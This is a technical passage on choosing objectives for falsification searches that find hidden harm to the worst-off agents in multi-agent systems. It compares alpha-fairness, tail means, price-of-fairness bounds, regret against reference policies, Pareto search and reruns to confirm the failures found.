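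Hall and colleagues also allow mixing the mean directly with the score of the worst-off agent. With equal weights, B scores 4.99, C 5.00, A 9 and E 2. A threshold of 6 would flag B, C and E and pass A, as the minimum does, but the score would still respond to the other agents through the mean. Noise in the minimum would still affect the mixture, at half the strength.

### Alpha-fairness and the Nash product

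*Alpha-fairness* is a family of measures with a single setting, α, for how strongly the measure favours the worse-off. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, write it as

W(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α) for α ≥ 0 other than 1, and W(w) = Σᵢ log wᵢ for α = 1.

This is the sum when α = 0. When α = 1, maximising it is the same as maximising the Nash product with a benchmark of zero, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Network engineers call the result *proportional fairness*. As α grows without limit, the preferred allocation approaches the one that maximises the minimum.

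The raw values of W are hard to interpret, so the table converts each one into the score that would give the same W if all 100 agents had it. For α = 1, this is the geometric mean of the agents' scores.

| Case | Gini-discounted mean | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 (Nash product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone loses 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B: five agents lose everything | 9.48 | 9.48 | 6.29 | 0 |
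| C: one agent loses everything | 9.90 | 9.90 | 9.13 | 0 |
| D: one agent gains 990 | 10.10 | 11.88 | 10.60 | 10.47 |
| E: everyone loses 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If a share p of the agents have nothing and the rest have a, the converted score is a · (1 − p)^(1/(1−α)). B falls below A when α passes about 0.67, and C falls below A at about 0.91. C falls below E only when α exceeds 0.99. At α = 1, a single zero makes the whole score zero, so B and C become equal again. Nearly all of the change from the mean's ranking to the minimum's therefore happens in a narrow range just below 1, and a tester who picks a round number such as 0.5 or 1 will miss it.

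Testers often avoid the zeros by replacing very low scores with a small floor, as Aldridge did with a floor of 0.01 in the headphone market. The tester may have added the floor only to prevent a program error, but it determines how much one agent's starvation counts. With a floor of 0.01, the geometric mean is 7.42 in case B and 9.42 in case C, so C, the run with one starved agent, again looks milder than A. C falls below A only if the floor is less than about 0.0001.

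The Nash product also responds to proportional changes, which affects where a falsifier searches. Lowering one agent from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the product by the same factor as lowering another from 10 to 1. The search may therefore keep lowering an agent that already has almost nothing instead of finding a second victim.

### What protecting the worst-off can cost

A designer who repairs a starvation failure may have to give up some total welfare. Bertsimas and colleagues measure this by the *price of fairness*, a term they introduced in 2011. It is the share of the highest possible total that is lost when the designer maximises a fairness measure instead of the sum. They proved upper bounds on this share that hold for any allocation problem where each agent could get the same maximum on its own and where any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible. The bounds work out as follows:

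| Agents | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (Nash product) | Maximising the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| 10 | 34% | 47% | 67% |
| 100 | 64% | 81% | 96% |

Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, lowered the bound for two agents and the Nash product from 8.6% to 6.7% and proved that it cannot be lowered further. For larger groups, their bound is close to the earlier one, and the two are identical when the number of agents is a perfect square, such as 100.

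A network of 50 links in a row shows how much total throughput can fall when the minimum is maximised. Each of 50 short connections uses a different link, and each of 50 long connections uses all 50. Every link can carry one unit. The total is highest, at 50, when every short connection runs at full speed and the long ones get nothing. Maximising the minimum gives each connection 1/51 of a unit and reduces the total to 1.96, a loss of 96%.

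Half of the agents in that network starve, so the harm is not concentrated. A variation has 99 links, 99 short connections and one long connection. The table shows what each connection gets when the designer maximises different measures.

| What the designer maximises | Long connection | Each short connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| Gini-discounted mean | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| 5% tail mean | 0 | 1 | 99 |
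| Nash product (α = 1) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 98.0 |
| Alpha-fairness with α = 2 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 90.1 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |

Maximising the 5% tail mean starves the long connection, just as maximising the sum does. The tail contains five connections, and any gain for the long one takes the same amount from each of the four short ones, which lowers the mean. The dilution rule applies here too, through the objective the system is designed to maximise.

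The Nash product reduces the total by only 1%, but it gives the long connection a fiftieth of what it could have had. Bertsimas and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, the lowest score under alpha-fairness, as a share of the highest minimum possible, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for α = 1 and to 1/√n for α = 2. In large populations, a moderately fair rule can therefore leave somebody with almost nothing.

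These bounds describe the worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller. Cao and colleagues cite work that found a small price of fairness in a standard model of kidney exchange. But the price can also be higher than in the table when some agents can gain far more than others, and they find that it peaks when one agent's maximum gain is very large and all the others' are very small. Rescaling every agent to the same maximum removes this problem only if the scores merely express each agent's preferences. If the scores measure something real, such as minutes of delay or years of life, rescaling changes what the total means.

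A falsifier can score runs by the minimum without reducing the total, because scoring a run does not change how the system allocates anything. The total falls only when designers change the allocation in response to what the falsifier finds. If a falsifier reported that the long connection was getting 0.01, designers could raise it to 0.09, which would lower the total by about 8 units, while full equality would lower it by 48.

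## Stating the failure so that the search finds hidden, plausible and avoidable harm

A falsifier returns the run that its objective scores as worst, so a tester can compare metrics by checking which of the five test cases the falsifier would return under each one. In the table, rank 1 is the case scored as worst, and an equals sign marks a tie. The ranks assume that all five cases are equally probable and that the falsifier can reach them all.

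| What the falsifier optimises | A | B | C | D | E | Case it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or total | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | E |
| Minimum | 4 | 1= | 1= | 5 | 3 | B or C |
| Leximin | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | B |
| Smooth minimum, k = 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | E |
| Smooth minimum, k = 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | B |
| Averaged robustness, threshold 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | E |
| Gini coefficient | 4= | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4= | D |
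| Jain's index | 4= | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4= | D |
| 5% tail mean | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | B |
| 10% tail mean | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | E |
| 5% tail mean with a tenth of the weight on the mean | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | B |
| Gini-discounted mean | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | E |
| Half mean, half minimum | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | E |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | E |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 0.9 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | E |
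| Nash product | 4 | 1= | 1= | 5 | 3 | B or C |

Half of these sixteen objectives return E, in which every agent has lost 80% of its welfare. An operator would notice that without a search. If the falsifier can't reach E, three of those eight objectives (the mean, the Gini-discounted mean and alpha-fairness with α = 0.5) return A, and the other five return B. Both inequality indices return D, where nobody has lost anything. No objective returns C alone, because B always scores at least as badly as C.

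### Requiring a healthy average

A search is most useful for harm that the operator's usual figure doesn't reveal. The tester can make this a condition of the search:

minimise T(w) subject to mean(w) ≥ 9.5,

where T(w) is the 5% tail mean. The condition rules out A and E. Of the other three cases, B has the lowest tail mean, so the falsifier returns B.

The tail mean also returned B without the condition, but only because none of the five cases is a complete collapse. A blackout that cuts off all 100 agents would have a tail mean of 0, the same as B. The condition keeps the search away from blackouts, which are probably easier to cause than the starvation of exactly five agents.

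A and E need a separate search that minimises the mean, with a failure threshold of 9.5. Together, the two searches cover every possible run. But the search on the mean returns the largest shared loss first, so it could miss a run with a mean of 9.4 in which six agents starve and nobody gains. The tester should therefore record the tail mean in both searches.

C still passes when the failure threshold for the tail mean is 5, so a tester who wants to find cases with a single victim has to repeat the search with a tail of one agent and accept the extra noise.

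The condition also limits how many agents can starve unnoticed. The limit is five if nobody gains, and nine if each of the others gains 0.5. A large windfall removes the limit almost entirely, because the mean is 10 when 99 agents have nothing and one has 1,000. The mean hides this harm, so a tester who wants to know what the operator would miss should calculate the mean as the operator does. A tester who is looking only for harm to a few can cap each score at 10 before averaging, which lowers this mean to 0.1. B still passes, with a capped mean of exactly 9.5.

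These are all calculations on the test cases. FairTest, which searches for unfair outcomes among trained agents, set no condition on the team's total.

### Weighing probability against severity

Adaptive stress testing can search for this kind of failure if the tester changes the reward at the end of each run. The adversary still gets the log-likelihood of every disturbance, and then

- 0 if T(w) < 5 and mean(w) ≥ 9.5;
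- −a − b × [max(0, T(w) − 5) + max(0, 9.5 − mean(w))] otherwise, where a and b are large constants.

The expression in square brackets is the distance to failure, which is how far the tail mean still has to fall plus how far the mean has to recover.

Like the basic reward, this one favours likely, mild harm. Suppose a power dip with a 1 in 1,000 chance leaves five agents with 4.9 each, while a fault with a 1 in 100,000 chance leaves five agents with nothing. Both count as failures, so the falsifier returns the power dip because its log-likelihood is higher (−6.9, compared with −11.5 for the fault).

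To make severity count, the tester can add λ × (5 − T(w)) to the reward for a failure. This adds 0.1λ for the power dip and 5λ for the fault, so the fault has the higher total reward once λ exceeds about 0.94. Each further point that the tail mean falls offsets a scenario being e^λ times less probable, which is a factor of 2.7 for λ = 1 and about 20 for λ = 3.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) rewarded severity when testing software that predicts an aircraft's path. They counted a run as a failure if the software's length for a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's angle and radius. They scaled their distance measure by a factor of 100 to keep the log-likelihood from dominating the reward.

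Their reward adds the log-likelihood to the severity and, if the run fails, multiplies the result by 100. The sum is often negative, so multiplying it can make a failure score worse than a near miss. With a log-likelihood of −50, a run that misses failure by 10 units scores −60, but one that fails by 10 units scores −4,000. The method still worked for them because the worst failures were more than 1,000 units past the threshold. A welfare tester would be safer adding a bonus for failure than multiplying.

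Expected harm is another way to make the trade. Nagaraj and Lee calculate it by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach. The power dip is then about 50 times worse than the fault, because it is 100 times as probable and each of its five victims loses about half as much. This measure seems right for losses that agents recover from, but less convincing for irreversible ones. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works for irreversible harm, because detecting it afterwards cannot undo it.

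Calculating expected harm also requires a probability, but stress testing often provides only a probability density for one exact path. Lee and colleagues report a near-collision with a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ and treat such figures only as relative measures. A mild failure may be far more common than its most probable path suggests if thousands of slightly different paths can produce it.

Log-likelihoods can also penalise slow failures for their length alone. The totals that Julian and colleagues report for their taxiing aircraft imply a penalty of about 0.92 for every step, even one without a disturbance. Their 26-step path scored 27.7 below their 11-step path, and this penalty on the 15 extra steps accounts for 13.8 of the difference. To remove it, a tester can subtract the log-likelihood of the most probable disturbance at each step, so that an undisturbed step scores zero. The score for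 a slow starvation would then fall only because of the disturbances the adversary used to cause it.

### Harm that a better policy would have prevented

To screen out agents that do badly under any rules, like the sensor with a dead battery, the falsifier can compare the system under test with a *reference policy*, another way of running the same system, in the same scenario x:

gap(x) = T(w under the reference policy) − T(w under the system under test).

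If the worst-off do equally badly under both policies, the gap is zero. If they got 0 but would have got 9 under the reference policy, the gap is 9. The tester should also keep the failure threshold, so that getting 12 instead of 20 doesn't count as harm.

*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaOpt, a tool for finding the inputs on which a fast, approximate method falls furthest behind the best possible solution or another method. The user describes both methods mathematically, and MetaOpt rewrites the search as a single problem for a standard solver.

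One method they study is demand pinning, which Microsoft uses to route traffic on its wide-area network. It sends every small demand along its shortest path and optimises the routes of the rest. In one example, three customers want to send 50, 100 and 100 units. Pinning puts the smallest demand on links that the other two need, so each customer gets 50, for a total of 150. If the smallest demand took a longer route, all three customers could send their full demand, for a total of 250.

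The welfare score determines how much of this harm shows up in the gap. If the score is the amount of traffic delivered, the worst-off customer gets 50 units under both policies, so the gap in the minimum is zero. If it is the share of demand that the network meets, the worst-off customer gets 50% with pinning and 100% with the better routing.

On a 197-node network, MetaOpt found demands for which pinning carried less traffic than the optimum, with a gap equal to 33.9% of total link capacity. The worst inputs had many small demands between distant points. Namyar and colleagues therefore changed the rule to pin only small demands between nearby points, which cut the largest gap by a factor of 12.5 in one setting. Designers can thus learn what to change from a gap, but not from a starved agent that nobody could have helped.

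MetaOpt compared total traffic, so it could miss a starved customer. In the earlier network with 99 short connections and one long one, the policy with the highest total gives the long connection nothing. A system that starves the long connection has no gap against that policy. The reference policy must therefore protect the worst-off.

MetaOpt also needs a mathematical model of the system, which nobody has for a group of AI agents. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) presents *LENS*, which needs only to run the system and score the result. It learns by trial and error which edits to an input widen the gap. A traffic controller based on a language model had an accuracy above 99.5% on held-out traffic, but LENS found traffic for which the controller fell short of the optimum by 57.5% of the network's total capacity. For demand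 pinning, LENS eventually matched MetaOpt's gap without access to the rule.

Researchers who train learning agents use the term *regret* for the gap between how well an agent did and how well it could have done. In *unsupervised environment design*, an adversary builds the levels on which an agent trains. An adversary rewarded only for lowering the agent's score could build levels that nobody can solve. Rewarding it for regret prevents this, because an impossible level has no regret. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) uses regret to test a trained multi-agent policy, searching for varied situations in which the policy does much worse than it could have.

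### Evidence for comparing with a baseline

Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, tested whether such a comparison helps. They had a language model write rules for accepting or rejecting requests to a GPU server with limited capacity. They measured a rule's value as the total value of the requests it accepted, and the baseline was first come, first served. They changed only what they told the model to optimise, and tested the resulting rules on new streams of requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

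| What the language model optimised | Average improvement over the baseline | Streams worse than the baseline | Average change on the worst 5% of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference from the baseline | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| The same, with a search for harder training streams | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% worse |
| 95th percentile of the cost | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% better |
| 95th percentile of the difference from the baseline | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% better |
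| Tail mean of the difference from the baseline | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% better |

Searching for harder streams did not help while the objective was a mean. The rules rejected low-value requests so that better ones could be accepted later. This worked on long streams and failed on short ones, and the gains outweighed the failures.

The two rows with percentiles show what comparing each stream with the baseline adds. A high cost may only mean that a stream was difficult, so a rule that lowers the 95th percentile of cost may be improving the wrong streams. Fewer streams got worse when the objective used the difference from the baseline, and fewer still when it used the whole tail of those differences. These are averages over five attempts per objective, and the results for the mean objective varied widely between attempts.

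The tail here consists of streams, each scored by a total, so a customer whose requests the rule always rejected would not show up in any row. The experiment was also about designing rules, so it only indirectly supports using the same comparison in a falsifier.

### What a reference policy costs and assumes

Every scenario needs at least one more run. Finding the best possible policy can take far more computation, and Karimi and colleagues report that existing tools need minutes to hours even on small problems. LENS calls a language model and a solver for each score. Scoring only every fourth edit made it 2.8 times faster, but the largest gap it found was 13% smaller.

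It takes less work to use an existing policy as the reference, such as the previous version of the system. Lee and colleagues ran their collision-avoidance software and its predecessor in two simulators with the same random seeds, and rewarded the adversary when the new system failed and the old one didn't. However, a weak reference understates how much better a policy could have done. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* compares the tested policy with several imperfect ones, since each may do well in different situations, and treats the result as a lower limit on the true regret. Finding no gap between the tested policy and the references therefore doesn't prove that the harm was unavoidable.

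Taking the best of several reference runs introduces an error in the other direction. If chance alone makes scores vary, the best of ten runs of the *same* policy will be about 1.5 standard deviations above its average, and that gap looks like avoidable harm. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), two learning agents each compared their own reward with the other's best over several attempts. They learned complex behaviour less well than with ordinary rewards, and the paper suggests noise in the regret as the reason.

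A quick calculation can exclude some unavoidable harm from the search in advance. Karimi and colleagues use a similar shortcut when they pack virtual machines onto servers. They divide the total demand by the capacity of one server to get the minimum number of servers that any packing needs. If the baseline uses only that many, no rule can do better on that input. For welfare, the tester can work out what each agent would get if it had the whole system to itself. If an agent would still score below the threshold, no allocation can bring it up to the threshold, so the tester can leave it out.

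Leaving such agents out of both welfare vectors also prevents them from masking harm to others. If a disturbance starves five agents who would each have had 10 under the reference policy, but five dead sensors fill the tail under both policies, the gap is 0. Excluding the sensors raises the gap to 10.

The tester could instead subtract each agent's score under the reference from its actual score, and average the five largest losses. Dead sensors then have no effect. But if the reference starves five different agents, this measure gives a gap of 10, even though switching policies would only move the harm to other agents. The gap between the two tail means would be 0, so it seems the better measure once the hopeless agents are excluded.

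Three assumptions can make harm look more avoidable than it is:

- **The reference knows too much.** The optimum in Karimi and colleagues' server example knows all future requests, which no real rule does. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a related trap in training, where the adversary ends up choosing only levels whose regret the agent cannot reduce further. A falsifier could get stuck the same way on scenarios that only a clairvoyant policy could handle.
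- **The reference sacrifices everyone else.** In the network with one long connection, full equality nearly halves the total. If the reference may give up at most 5% of the total, it can offer the long connection only about 0.05. The tester should hold the reference to a healthy average too.
- **The agents behave the same under both policies.** Traders or AI agents may respond to new rules with new strategies. Even in Lee and colleagues' simulators, the same seeds could produce different disturbances once the two systems had acted differently. The tester can fix outside events such as faults and demand, but has to let the agents react.

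### Hard constraints, weighted sums and Pareto search

The objective now has four parts: a healthy mean, a low tail mean, a probable scenario and a large gap. How the tester combines them affects what the search returns.

A *hard constraint* discards every run that breaks a condition. It is easy to explain, but it rejects a mean of 9.49 and accepts 9.50, and it gives a search that is outside the limit no information about how to get back within it. Zhang and colleagues tried three gentler methods for limits on a system's inputs, using three simulated systems and 17 requirements. They made the limit part of the requirement, gave the limit strict priority over the requirement, or gave it priority and also skipped the simulation whenever an input broke it. No method was best throughout, but the two with strict priority seemed better on average. Skipping the simulation works for a limit on the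 scenario, such as a maximum load, but not for a limit on the mean, which the tester learns only by running the scenario.

Limiting the search to realistic scenarios can reduce the largest gap it finds by a lot or hardly at all. When Namyar and colleagues allowed large demands only between nearby points, the largest gap for demand pinning fell from 33.9% to 33.4%. When Alizadeh and colleagues kept demands within the range of the training data, the gap for the language-model controller fell from 57.5% to 15.4%, so most of the larger gap came from traffic that the operator may never see. Running the search with and without the limits shows how much they change the result.

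A *weighted sum* adds the parts together, so every result depends on the weights and units, as the scaling by Moss and colleagues illustrates. It also lets one part make up for another. Suppose the falsifier maximises mean(w) − λ × T(w) to find a high average with a low tail. With λ = 0.5, D scores 14.9 and B scores 9.975, so the search returns D, the windfall. It returns B only when λ is above about 0.99, and no weight makes it return C.

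*Pareto search* needs no weights. Like FairTest's filter, it keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats across all the aims. If the two aims are a high mean and a low tail mean, it keeps B, C and D and drops A and E. This finds C but also keeps the harmless D. The list also grows quickly with the number of aims. Among 1,000 runs with unrelated scores, it keeps about 7 with two aims and about 76 with four.

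These weaknesses suggest combining the approaches. The tester sets hard limits on the scenarios, gives strict priority to those with a healthy mean and a tail mean below 5, and then runs a Pareto search with only two objectives, the probability of the scenario and the size of the gap. The search keeps both likely mild harms and unlikely severe ones, so nobody has to choose λ in advance. Researchers have tested parts of this method separately, mostly on cars, aircraft and networks, but the whole combination is untested on a welfare vector.

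### Confirming what the search finds

Picking the worst of many noisy runs exaggerates the harm, whether the metric is the tail mean or the minimum. Rerunning the chosen scenario with fresh random seeds removes the exaggeration, because the new runs weren't used to choose the scenario.

Namyar and colleagues ran into this problem with a method that splits traffic demands into random groups. MetaOpt searched for demands that caused a large average gap over a few random splits. With too few splits, it found demands that were tailored to those splits and did much less harm on 100 new ones. Five splits were enough to avoid most of this overfitting while keeping the search fast.

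Before rerunning a test, the tester has to decide which random events to keep as part of the scenario and which to redraw. A storm or failed link that is part of the scenario should stay, but the order in which messages arrive should probably be redrawn. When the adversary works by choosing seeds, as in Lee and colleagues' tests, the seed controls both kinds of event, so the tester has to separate them before learning much from a rerun. This step is unnecessary for a system without randomness, because a single bad input is enough to prove the failure.

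Twenty reruns give a rough estimate of the failure rate. If all 20 fail, the true rate is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. If none fail, it could still be as high as 14%, which may be worth acting on when the harm is severe. The reruns should include the reference policy, so that chance doesn't inflate the gap.

The same reruns show whether the harm falls on the same agents. If five of 100 agents starve in every run and chance alone selects them, each agent should starve about once in 20 runs. The probability that at least one agent starves in six or more of those 20 runs is about 3%. The rules probably put an agent that starves this often at a consistent disadvantage, and the designer can look for what sets it apart. If the victims change every time, the designer should look for a shortage that the system always passes on to somebody.

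A search may find the same fault many times in slightly different forms. The search by Moss and colleagues produced failures in 4,394 of 5,000 runs, compared with 5 for random testing. But many of those failures came from two identical points in a row on the flight plan, and some differed only slightly.

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes using *quality-diversity* search for this problem, to find failures that are both serious and different in how the tested policy behaves. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) treats the predicted likelihood of failure and the variety of scenarios as separate aims. Variety of scenarios is a weaker test than variety of behaviour, because a hundred different storms can starve the same agent through the same rule. For welfare, a tester could sort confirmed failures by the type of agent that starved, how long it took and which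 rule or shortage caused it, then keep the worst run of each kind. A run with a single starved agent, as in C, would then stay on the list even if the search had found many runs like B.
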